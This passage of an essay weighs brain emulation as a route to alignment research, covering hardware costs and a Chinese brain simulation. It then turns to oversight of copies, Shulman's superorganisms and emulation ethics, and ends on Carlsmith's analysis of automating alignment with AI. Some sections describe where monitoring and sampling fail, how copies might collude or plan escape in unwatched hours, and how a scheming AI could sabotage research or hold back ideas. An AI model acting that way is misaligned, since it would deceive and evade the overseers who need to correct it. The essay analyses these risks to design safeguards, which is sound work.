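The total is also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. An Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as the unit of AI computing capacity, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the arithmetic would take 209,000 of them. At 16 bytes per synapse, the brain's state fills 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes), which needs 34,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But the program also has to read all this data 10,000 times a second, which would take nine million H100s at 3 terabytes a second per chip.

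Nearly all of this work is wasted. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in almost every step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far its state has decayed since the last one. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but at one spike a second the program does one update per second instead of 10,000. This cuts the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only about 44-fold, and the critics allow for a 10- to 50-fold reduction in practice.

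They then add long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory, and store some of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. For one emulation in real time, the requirements in H100s become:

| Limit | Updating every synapse at every step, no learning | Updating synapses when spikes arrive, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
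| Memory capacity | 34,000 | about 44,000 |

Memory capacity now determines the machine's size, because a synapse takes up memory even when idle. The bandwidth figures assume 64 bytes of traffic per update and chips that reach only 10 to 30% of their peak bandwidth, because each neuron's synapses are scattered across memory.

The critics published a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the middle figure. The upper end is the 44,000 in the table, rounded down. The lower figures depend on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses to save memory.

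### Checking the inputs

Simulating the neurons takes 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is within the range Zanichelli and colleagues give for a neuron of this type, from a few hundred to well over a thousand. They expect event-driven updating to reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, even with detailed neurons. On these inputs it can reduce the total by at most about 47-fold, because the neurons alone account for a forty-seventh of the original total.

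The choice of chip speed makes a bigger difference. The report compares its requirements with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak of over 100 exaflops (10²⁰ operations a second). At that rating, 14,000 H100s could do the arithmetic even without event-driven updating. The critics' figure of 67 trillion operations a second per H100 is better, because the peak rating includes circuits designed to multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which are of little use for scattered spikes.

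Pruning is the weakest step. To get from 3.5 petabytes to the 2 petabytes assumed in the middle figure, engineers would have to delete about two-fifths of the brain's synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly afterwards. This is an odd way to save hardware, because the upload's whole value lies in being a faithful copy of one person, and some of the weak synapses may hold recent or rarely used memories. A cautious project would plan for 40,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents per emulation and test pruning in mice before relying on the 20,000 figure.

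El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has just over 5.4 petabytes of memory, almost exactly the amount needed for 170 trillion synapses at 32 bytes each. The 32-byte figure includes learning and assumes no savings from lower precision. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million.

### Why about five times real time

A spike in one part of the brain can affect a neuron anywhere else, so the chips have to stay synchronised. If they synchronise after every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time, an emulation running at real time has 100 microseconds to complete each step, and one running s times faster has 100/s microseconds.

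With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, each time step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nearly nine for synapses and communication. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it lasts one microsecond, roughly the time a message needs to cross the network and return.

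Adding chips speeds up the emulation, but with diminishing returns. Increasing their number fivefold, to 100,000, would less than double the speed, and the emulation could then run at about nine times real time. Simulating the neurons would take about two microseconds, but communication would still take nearly nine.

The chips may not need to synchronise so often. In a real brain, signals between distant neurons take a millisecond or more to arrive, so a program could calculate ten steps before exchanging all the spikes at once, provided that neurons with faster connections share a chip. Using the same figures, that would raise the limit for 20,000 chips from five to about eight.

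Memory bandwidth probably limits the speed further, though. After pruning, the synapses need about 6 petabytes of memory traffic for each subjective second. The 20,000 H100s have a peak bandwidth of 60 petabytes a second, but would achieve only 6 to 18 with scattered data. That allows one to three times real time, or less if neurons fire more than once a second on average. Five times real time is therefore a reasonable ceiling for this design, but it would probably run slower.

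These limits are far below the thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's example of the four-year lead. That example assumed plentiful hardware and did not depend on any particular design. People who expect a millionfold speed-up usually get that figure by comparing the individual components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at up to about 100 metres a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second and signals in a wire or fibre travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

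The comparison holds for a machine in which every neuron and synapse has its own circuit, wired directly to its neighbours, but nobody has built one at close to this scale. On an H100, millions of neurons take turns using the same circuits, and most of the electronics' speed advantage is lost waiting for data. A thousandfold speed-up would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each simulation step. Data takes longer than that to cross the network, and buying more chips would not fix this. A millionfold speed-up would leave a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light travels three centimetres.

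### The Fudan simulation

The nearest thing to a full-scale trial is a simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, a paper they later revised, describe a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics chips. Other writers usually date the run to 2024 and give its speed as 1/120 of real time. That was the slowest of three results:

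| Average firing rate | Computing time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|
| about 7 spikes a second | 65 seconds |
| about 15 | 78.8 seconds |
| about 30 | 118.8 seconds |

The first row is closest to a real brain, so 1/65 is the fairer figure. Firing rates rose more than fourfold across the three results, but computing time less than doubled. A straight line through the results suggests that simulating one second with no firing would still have taken roughly 50 seconds. Most of the computing time therefore went to work that the program repeats at every step whether or not anything fires. Event-driven synapses would not remove this work, which includes updating neurons, starting messages and waiting for the slowest chip.

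To speed up communication, Lu and colleagues placed groups of neurons that exchange many signals on the same chip, which cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to about half. They also sent messages between groups of chips through relay chips. Even so, each one-millisecond exchange took 65 milliseconds. An emulation running at five times real time would have to finish a step in 20 microseconds, more than 3,000 times faster, while simulating more complicated neurons. The Fudan chips had only 16 gigabytes of memory each and were much slower than an H100, so newer hardware would close part of the gap.

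The run also used far less memory bandwidth than was theoretically available. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same project, lists a bandwidth of one terabyte a second per chip, or 14 petabytes a second for the whole machine. At 64 bytes per update, moving the synapses' data for one second of brain activity should have taken about 1.5 seconds at the lower firing rate. The run took 43 times as long, which is an efficiency of about 2%. Programmers could certainly improve on that, but it makes the critics' assumption of 10 to 30% seem optimistic.

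The run gives some support to the lower end of their memory estimate. The machine had 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would fit on 10,000 H100s without pruning. But the Fudan synapses had fixed strengths and could not learn, so 10,000 H100s is a plausible size only for a simple frozen emulation, not for a copy that has to learn.

Lu and colleagues estimated the simulation's wiring between regions from brain scans of one of their own team, but it was not an emulation of him or anyone else. They fitted the model's settings using a version with only 200 million neurons, then scaled it up. The fitted model closely followed the scanner's slow blood-flow signal when the subject was at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the average was only 0.53 when he was rating pictures.

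The simulation's accuracy also depended on its time step. With steps of one millisecond, the neurons' voltages were about 5% off after one second, compared with a run using steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grew over longer periods. That was acceptable for matching a brain scan taken every 0.8 seconds, but a research copy has to run for months, which is a good reason to use shorter steps despite the extra computation.

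### What a fleet would cost

Suppose a project runs 20 emulations on 20,000 H100-equivalents each and rents the chips for $2 an hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour for each emulation

20 × $40,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $7 billion a year

At five times real time, an upload experiences five subjective hours per clock hour, so each subjective hour costs $8,000. Before deducting time spent waiting (Amdahl's law), the fleet would do 100 researcher-years of work per calendar year, at about $70 million each. That output is a sixth of what the 600 people in technical AI safety did in 2025.

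If a researcher's copy reproduces the brain's learning processes, it will probably need sleep, since sleep helps make memories last. Pausing the copy between tasks would not replace sleep. A copy that sleeps eight hours out of 24 has 16 waking hours, at $12,000 each. If it works for eight of them, each working hour costs $24,000, about 120 times the $200 that a project might pay a senior specialist.

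A frozen emulation would be cheaper to use because operators could restart it from a rested state every few hours, making nearly every hour they paid for a working hour. At $8,000, it would still cost 40 times as much as the specialist.

These prices assume the copies run at the full five times real time. If memory traffic limits them to between one and three times real time, a subjective hour costs $13,000 to $40,000 and the fleet completes only 20 to 60 researcher-years of work per year. Without pruning, the cost of chips also roughly doubles.

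A copy would also need some kind of body and surroundings. A sceptic who estimated the cost of running an upload in 2023 added 50% for these. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over how much of the body matters. A generic body may be enough, since people keep their memories and identity after losing limbs or senses. But hormones and other body chemistry affect mood and drive, so a project may have to model them too if the copy is to keep the original's motivation.

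### Simpler brains and special chips

The estimate depends on choices that nobody can yet settle by experiment. This is how some of them would change the number of H100s needed for one emulation in real time:

| Assumption | H100s | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons, synapses that learn | about 44,000 | memory capacity |
| Simple neurons, fixed synapses as at Fudan | about 10,000 | memory capacity |
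| Neurons with 500 compartments | about 230,000 | arithmetic |
| One byte per synapse | about 2,100 | memory capacity |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, no copy of individual synapses | about 15 | arithmetic |

Simplifying the neurons barely reduces the size of the machine, because the synapses take up nearly all the memory. Schons estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips even with the simplest neurons, and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. Simple neurons could make an emulation faster, since they need so little arithmetic that communication would be the main obstacle to a tenfold speed-up. But they would also make it less faithful, because they leave out the calculations that real neurons carry out in their branches.

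More detailed models cost much more to run. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing one researcher, say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments for each neuron. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons' arithmetic alone would cost about $460,000 an hour at real-time speed, and a project would struggle to afford even one copy.

The last row uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain's abilities. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $30 an hour. But the estimate is for a computer that performs the brain's tasks, given the right software, which it could do without reproducing anyone's neurons. Writing that software would require the understanding that Byrnes says emulators lack. A copy that stored even one byte for each of a person's synapses would need 2,100 chips and cost over $4,000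 an hour.

Special-purpose chips might do better. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it and compute only when spikes arrive. One of the largest such systems, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these machines to hold all the neurons in a human brain and about 1,300 to hold the synapses.

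Custom hardware is also risky while the biology is uncertain. Programmers can correct a mistaken synapse model on an H100 in an afternoon, but correcting one built into a custom chip may require designing and manufacturing a new chip. Zanichelli and colleagues add that detailed neuron models change continuously, which makes them hard to fit into a purely event-driven design. Custom chips therefore look more useful for a second generation of emulations, after researchers learn which details matter.

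### How many the world could run

The critics relied on a forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Estimates based on chip sales put the stock at a little over 15 million at the start of 2026. If all those chips ran emulations, they could run about 750 at the middle estimate, or 340 without pruning. A project with 1% of the world's chips could run seven emulations. At five times real time, those seven would do 35 researcher-years of work a year.

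If the remaining alignment work matches the middle estimate, finishing it in a decade would take 800 to 1,800 emulations at that speed. They would need 16 to 36 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips in existence at the start of 2026, and would cost $280 billion to $630 billion a year.

No one will run an upload at 2026 prices, however. Between 2004 and 2024, the memory in a leading supercomputer grew about 540-fold, from 10 terabytes in Japan's Earth Simulator to 5.4 petabytes in El Capitan. If the two machines cost roughly the same and the trend continued until 2040, the same money would buy about 80 times as much memory as in 2026. A subjective hour would then cost about $100 instead of $8,000, and a working hour about $300. This forecast relies on only two machines, and the price of memory has fallen more slowly since about 2010 than before. If it fell only tenfold by 2040,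 a working hour would cost $2,400.

Cheaper memory would let a project run more copies, but it wouldn't make any one of them much faster. Each copy would still have to wait for messages to cross the room between machines, and their travel time has barely improved in years.

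## Overseeing emulated researchers

A trusted researcher's human limits protect her colleagues if they have misjudged her. She works at about their speed, goes home at night and can do only one job at a time, so if she starts behaving oddly, they have time to notice before she does much harm. An emulation of her would lack these limits. Operators could run twenty copies at once, each at five times human speed, and could pause or restart any of them.

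A project would need to trust the original researcher, and trust that the copy matches her and stays the same. Colleagues can judge the original by her record, and tests before first use can show roughly how well the copy matches her. Nobody has ever spent years running at high speed among copies of herself, so only continued supervision can show whether the copy stays the same.

The isolation would be hard to relieve. To a copy running at five times real time, a visitor speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would seem to say one word every two seconds, and a weekly meeting would happen once every five subjective weeks. Operators could slow a copy down for a conversation, but it would still spend most of its life among other copies. A ten-year project would last fifty subjective years for each copy, longer than most careers, and people's values can change a lot over a career even with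 normal social contact.

Copying also changes what happens if the project has misjudged someone. Suppose a selection panel has a 5% chance of being wrong about any one person. Twenty copies of one person then have a 5% chance of all being untrustworthy from the start. If the project instead uploads twenty different people, there is a 64% chance that at least one is untrustworthy, but almost no chance that most are. Copies of one person are therefore safer if a single bad worker could cause a disaster, while a mixed group is safer if serious harm would take a majority. A project can make a mixed group the safer choice by limiting what any worker can do alone, and the honest workers can then report a dishonest one.

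### Who may volunteer

A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* worried that volunteers for a fatal scan would be atypical, or even fanatics. Another commenter replied that the existence of astronauts disproves this, and said they would sooner risk death to go to cyberspace than to the moon. Someone else suggested recruiting the terminally ill.

The first commenter did not think astronauts were comparable to uploads. Astronauts who survive get to go home, and those who die do so quickly and completely. An upload faces certain physical death, an uncertain revival, and probably a damaged mind in a world with little to see or touch. Another participant responded by citing the 31 climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top.

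Sane people such as climbers and astronauts accept terrible risks, but they hope to survive. Whether an upload volunteer can hope to survive depends on what she thinks a person is. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. A volunteer who holds the first view would regard the scan as a dangerous operation, so her willingness to have it is weak evidence of fanaticism.

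Fanatics could still be heavily over-represented among the volunteers. Suppose one researcher in a hundred is a fanatic, half of the fanatics would volunteer, and only 1% of everyone else would. Among 10,000 researchers, 50 fanatics and 99 others would volunteer, so about a third of the volunteers would be fanatics. If a panel rejected 90% of the fanatics and 10% of the others, 5 fanatics and 89 others would remain, or about one fanatic in nineteen. But at the same rates, a technical field of 600 people would supply three fanatics and six others, which leaves a panel very little choice.

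Terminally ill researchers would add few candidates. Roughly one or two in a thousand working-age people die each year, so the field would lose about one member a year, sometimes too suddenly for a scan. Illness or treatment might also have damaged a candidate's brain, and the scan would preserve that damage.

A person willing to die for a cause may also be willing to break rules for it, so a sensible panel would look for someone who has often accepted decisions she disagreed with and has given up authority when asked. Doctors and advisers with no stake in the project should explain the risks to her. She should be free to change her mind until the procedure begins, and the project should not employ her family or pay for her medical care.

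### What the copies may reach

A copy that does experiments needs access to AI models and computers, so it has more ways to do harm than a copy that only does theory. The project could start every copy with only a library and something to write with, and give it more access as it builds a track record. No copy should control its own hardware, make further copies, alter the records that reviewers read, or deal with outsiders without supervision. If a copy wants to run an experiment, it could send the design to human staff, who would run it on separate machines and return the results.

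These rules would greatly slow an experimenter but barely affect a theorist. For each day that staff take to approve an experiment, the copy waits five days of its own time, adding to the waiting that already limits the benefit of speed.

Even a copy with no access to machines can influence the people who read its work. It might spend several subjective years learning what persuades a particular supervisor. Staff should therefore work in pairs when they talk to copies, record every conversation and change posts regularly.

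### Three hundred hours of activity for each hour of review

A copy that runs around the clock at five times real time lives through 120 subjective hours a day. Spending one hour of review on each of those hours would take 15 people working eight hours a day. Twenty copies would need 300 reviewers, half as many people as there are in the whole technical field, or 420 if the reviewers take weekends off.

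Much of that time is sleep or leisure, though, and people can read notes faster than a researcher produces them. If each copy works eight subjective hours out of 24 and writes 500 words an hour, twenty copies write 400,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, that is about 27 hours of reading, which three or four reviewers could manage. But checking a proof takes much longer than reading it, and a copy that was planning something would probably leave it out of its notes.

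The project could reduce the load by slowing the copies or by checking only a sample:

| Arrangement for twenty copies | Subjective hours to review each day | Hours per hour of one reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Five times real time, round the clock | 2,400 | 300 |
| Real time, round the clock | 480 | 60 |
| Real time, eight hours a day | 160 | 20 |
| Five times real time, random 5% sample | 120 | 15 |

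Slowing the copies to real time gives up the main advantage of uploading and saves hardly any money, because the size of the machine depends on how much memory a brain needs. The fleet would still cost about $7 billion a year but complete only 20 researcher-years of work, at $350 million each.

Sampling keeps the speed, but it catches habits much better than single acts. If reviewers examine a random 5% of hours, they have a 5% chance of seeing something a copy does only once. The chance rises to about even if the copy does it in 14 different hours, and to 95% if it does it in 59. These figures assume that reviewers would recognise what they saw. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting carelessness and slow changes of character, but it would probably miss a theft of data, which might need to happen only once.

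The project could instead review only finished results. Suppose each copy writes one report per subjective week. Twenty copies then produce 100 reports per calendar week, and if each report takes a person one day to check, 20 reviewers can keep up. This is affordable and focuses reviewers on the work people will use. But they would not see results the copies withheld, work the copies did on the side, or gradual changes in what the copies wanted.

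Regular pauses would stop the copies from getting too far ahead. If a copy lives for w subjective days between reviews, runs at speed s, and then waits r calendar days for each review,

effective speed = w / (w/s + r)

With s at 5 and r at one day, the results are:

| Subjective time between reviews | Time on the clock before each pause | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.8 hours | 0.8× |
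| 7 days | 34 hours | 2.9× |
| 30 days | 6 days | 4.3× |

Daily reviews would make a copy slower than a living researcher. Weekly reviews would preserve more than half of its speed and look like a reasonable starting point, and copies that have done well could be reviewed less often. A copy paused for review would experience no wait, and another copy could use its machine in the meantime. With weekly reviews, about 34 copies could share twenty machines and keep them all busy. Each line of research would take longer, but the fleet's total output would barely fall, although the reviewers would have just as much to read.

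### Copies that check one another

Emulations could also do some of the supervising. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses this, including having unenhanced emulations watch enhanced ones. Supervisors running at the same speed as the workers could follow everything as it happened. With one supervisor for every four workers, a fleet of twenty would need five more machines, and the human staff could concentrate on five supervisors instead of twenty researchers. The arrangement depends on the supervisors reporting what they see.

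Shulman explains that copies made from one saved state start with the same motives and loyalties. Operators could test that state exhaustively, let each copy work for a short time, then delete it and start a fresh one before its values change. If the copies accept this, operators can produce any number of workers who share the same stable motives and can cooperate without laws or contracts. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves individually for shared aims. He compares them to a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as other copies could carry on her commitments.

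The copies' unity would help the project if they were loyal to it, but would help them act against it if they cared more about some other goal. They might not need to conspire, because each could guess what the others would decide by asking what she would do herself. If one copy supervised another and thought the other had good reason to break a rule, that would probably be because she reasoned the same way.

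Adding a supervisor copied from a second person can catch more misconduct than adding nine more copies of the first. Suppose that a supervisor normally catches 90% of serious misconduct, but there is a 5% chance that every copy of that person would overlook it, out of loyalty or because they share a blind spot. One supervisor then misses 14.5% of cases (5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%). Ten supervisors copied from the same person still miss 5%. Two supervisors copied from unrelated people miss only about 2%, provided that their loyalties and blind spots are independent.

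Shulman suggests mixed teams for a similar problem: verifying a treaty between two rival states, each run by its own superorganism. Every monitoring team would include copies from both sides, and each member would have her own way to raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Operators would regularly return the monitors to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. An alignment project could borrow most of this, with different institutions nominating the originals, but it would have to relax the limit on messages for the researchers, who need to exchange long arguments.

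The economist Robin Hanson thought Shulman had exaggerated how well copies would coordinate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Deleting copies after short jobs avoids this, but it also discards what they have learned, since there may be no way to merge several copies' experience into one mind. Hanson expected copies to coordinate mainly through ordinary contracts and property rights, with the advantage that an emulation could agree to the terms before anyone copied it. He accepted that copies with the same training would cooperate somewhat more easily.

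Hanson's objection suggests that a conspiracy of thousands is less likely, but an alignment project would have about twenty copies, and he observed that loyalty works best in small groups. Resetting copies every week would improve security by limiting how far they drift, but it would also prevent them from pursuing a problem for a year. For long projects, the researchers would have to keep their memories, while operators could regularly reset the supervisors.

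A commenter on Hanson's post added that the content of shared values matters more than the fact that they are shared. Copies of a person who puts herself first would compete with one another, and a group of psychopaths would gain little from being alike. Superorganisms need members who put the group above their own lives. A project that recruits people willing to die for AI safety would select for something close to that trait.

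### Who can stop the work

Any one of several people should be able to pause a copy at once without giving a reason, because pausing does it little harm. Restarting it should require at least two of them to agree. Deleting a copy is irreversible, so it should require a hearing before people outside the project.

The people with this power cannot work only office hours. Between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, a copy running at five times real time experiences 315 hours, or about thirteen days. The project would need staff on duty day and night, or machines that stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. The second arrangement is safer because the copies stop if the staff fall ill, disagree or fail to turn up.

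Some of these people should not answer to the sponsor, because obedient copies could be as dangerous as disobedient ones. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which considers whether AI could help make institutions permanent, points out that today people can delegate tasks only to other people, whose goals often differ from their own. That difference is a nuisance to employers, but it also means that staff may refuse a criminal order or tell a journalist about it. A sponsor who copied a researcher chosen for her obedience would remove that protection. Shulman warns that a government staffed by uniform copies could create a permanent totalitarian state, though it could also enforce a liberal constitution. The copies themselves should therefore have a protected way to complain to someone outside the project.

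### Checking results before anyone uses them

The harder it is for other people to check a copy's work, the more the project has to trust the copy. If the copy writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, software can verify each step, although a person still has to judge whether the theorem describes the real problem. If it reports an experiment, a separate team can repeat the experiment. If it argues that a training method will remain safe as AI systems become more capable, there may be no quick test, and readers have to rely on judgement, including the copy's own.

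Trust adds little to results that anyone can check, because an untrusted worker could produce them just as well. If mistakes could be fatal, no selection process can justify enough trust to rely on results that nobody can check. A trusted copy is most useful when checking is possible but slow and expensive. Reviewers can then use their confidence in the author to decide where to spend their time, but that confidence can't replace the review.

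A cautious project would release results in stages. Outside researchers would look for errors, another team would reproduce any experiments, and developers would try the method on weak systems before strong ones. At least one group should review the work without knowing which copy or person produced it, so that the original researcher's reputation doesn't influence them. Reviewers should also ask what else a result makes possible, because a discovery that makes AI systems safer may also help someone build a more powerful one.

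### Consent after the scan

Imposing most of these safeguards on an innocent person would seriously wrong them. In a 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulation, Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that even a 1% chance that an emulation's interests matter as much as a person's would be enough to require a justification for imposing such safeguards on it. They think a probability of at least 50% would be reasonable.

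Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company makes her safe by trial and error. It monitors her thoughts, deceives her about whether she has escaped, erases her memories, alters her goals, and deletes versions that misbehave. Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs against her: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They say that each would be easy to commit and that an ethical project would have to avoid or justify every one, but they don't claim that making an emulation safe must involve all ten.

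One of their objections is that nobody can obtain Emma's consent to the process that creates her, because she doesn't exist until it is under way. This is less of a problem for an upload of one volunteer, because the original can agree beforehand, and a faithful copy would remember agreeing and probably still hold the same opinions. The project would also have no reason to reshape the copy's values, since it chose the volunteer for those values.

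But two other objections from Bradley and Saad still apply. The first is that consent should be informed, and safety tests may depend on deceiving the copy. The second is that someone who consents now may not consent later, after she has changed. The original could agree in general terms that some of what her copies experience will be staged, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. The project could limit the deception, for example by promising never to fake a message from her family. But it could not promise to tell the copies which events were tests, so they might live for years without being sure that any opportunity or emergency was real.

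The original cannot sign away her copy's right to change its mind, just as a person cannot make a binding promise to remain a slave. A copy should therefore be able to resign. But it has no body to return to, and at $40,000 an hour, running one retired copy costs about $350 million a year. Even if memory were 80 times cheaper by 2040, retirement would still cost over $4 million a year. Unless the project has set this money aside, a copy can choose only between working and being switched off, which is hardly a free choice. Storing a paused copy until computers are cheaper would cost far less, but the copy would have to trust strangers to wake it.

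The original researcher should also leave instructions for a copy that turns out damaged. The first copies may wake up confused, frightened or in pain, and unable to consent. She could specify when operators should pause such a copy, how long they may try to repair it, and who should speak for it.

### Deletion, overwork and confinement

A project would be strongly tempted to run each copy only briefly. Shulman notes that people work much better when they are rested and interested. Operators could save a copy at its best moment, restart it from that point for every short task and delete it afterwards, which he thinks might raise output severalfold. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. If each task took one subjective hour, twenty machines running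 at five times real time would start and delete 876,000 copies a year, none of which would live long enough to feel overworked or enjoy an evening off.

People disagree about how bad this would be. Shulman notes that someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, because an almost identical copy carries on. Bradley and Saad regard the deleted Emmas as distinct people the company has destroyed. The first view is more plausible after an hour than after a year, when the copy has its own memories, friendships and unfinished work. A project could allow resets within a period the original chose in advance, perhaps a day, and require the copy's own agreement after that. Archiving copies instead of deleting them would avoid some irreversible mistakes, but Bradley and Saad ask when the company should make backups and what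 would stop someone from eventually destroying them.

Copies that keep their memories would need limits on working hours, measured in subjective time because a calendar month without a holiday is five months for a copy. They would also need some privacy, although unwatched hours are the best time to plan an escape. The project could record everything but seal the record of off-duty hours, and let reviewers open it only with permission from an outside body.

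Confinement is harder to make acceptable. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong no matter how much freedom she has inside. The comparison applies less to a volunteer, since submarine crews and Antarctic researchers also agree to be shut in for months. But they know when they will go home, and a copy would need an end date too. After that date, it would want to communicate freely, own property, and decide for itself how fast to run and whether to make more copies. By then it might know more about the weaknesses of AI systems and their safeguards than anyone alive. The project's overseers would have to either release it anyway or break the promise its consent depended on.

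Bradley and Saad consider the defence that mistreating an emulation is the lesser evil if the alternative is a disaster for humanity. They reply that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders this way, and that a race gets worse if every developer in it reasons like this. Their argument is aimed at a company that sells Emma's labour. An alignment project would have a better excuse, because its whole purpose would be to prevent a disaster, but its copies would also understand that excuse unusually well. They could accept it and put up with hard conditions, or they could decide that it equally justifies deceiving their overseers for humanity's sake. Decent treatment would at least remove one motive for such deception.

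## Giving alignment research to AI systems instead

An alternative to emulation is to have AI systems do the alignment research, which supporters call automated alignment research. People give the systems small, well-defined tasks and check the results. If the results are sound, people assign larger tasks, and each generation of systems helps make the next one safe. Unlike emulation, this approach doesn't require anyone to die for a brain scan, and the systems already exist.

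The plan looks circular because it relies on AI systems to work out how to make AI systems trustworthy. Its supporters reply that the first systems only need to match a good human researcher, and that people know something about checking work of that quality.

OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In episode *24* (2023) of the podcast AXRP, the host, interviewing Leike, summed up the plan as building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

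OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power. The team therefore never properly tested the idea. An emulation project inside an AI company could face the same shortage, because it would have to compete with the company's products for chips and would need a great many of them.

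### Work that is easy to check and work that is not

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined this plan in a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is a system that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research system first and use it to finish sooner. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the research system.

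The plan fails if people can't build the research system safely, or if no amount of research at that level is enough. Carlsmith would then consider never building superintelligence, or turning to enhanced human researchers. Emulation is the only kind of enhancement he knows of that would avoid the slowness of biology, and he thinks it might come with human values by default. He supports careful work on emulation, with help from AI, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on it.

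Much of his essay is about checking. He sorts research by how people judge whether it is any good:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | a score improves or it doesn't | making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | experts weigh experiments, predictions and mathematics | finding out how a model trained to write insecure code comes to misbehave in other ways |
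| Conceptual research | people think and argue, with no experiment to settle the matter in time | deciding whether a safety argument holds for systems that nobody has built |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research, where philosophers and forecasters often disagree indefinitely. He is therefore fairly hopeful about automating experimental alignment work and more worried about automating conceptual work.

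People can judge research by examining the work itself or by what they know about whoever produced it. A police investigator may believe a detailed alibi partly because she doubts that the suspect could invent one so consistent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent it. When researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually know that she was trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence about what an AI system was trying to do, so they have to examine its work more closely. Uploading a trusted researcher is an attempt to run her mind on a computer in such a way that what people know about her still applies.

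AI systems can help check the work. One system can argue that a result is right while another argues that it is wrong, or a team can split a long argument into steps and check each one. Carlsmith doubts that these methods work for every subject. A large team of untrained people would probably still misjudge new research in string theory, however well they divided it up. People can also study how a system behaves as tasks get harder. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three.

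Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using a lot of it to improve the checks. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of a system's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach those results, and learn which methods of checking help them most. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build his expert-level research system without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

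Scheming would make all of this harder. A scheming system covertly pursues its own goals, so it might sabotage research in ways designed to escape notice. It might also withhold good ideas, and checking the work it did hand over would not reveal this. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. If later models do scheme, he would first try to detect and prevent it. He regards getting research out of known schemers as a frightening last resort, suited only to work that people can check very thoroughly.

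### Ten problems with a score

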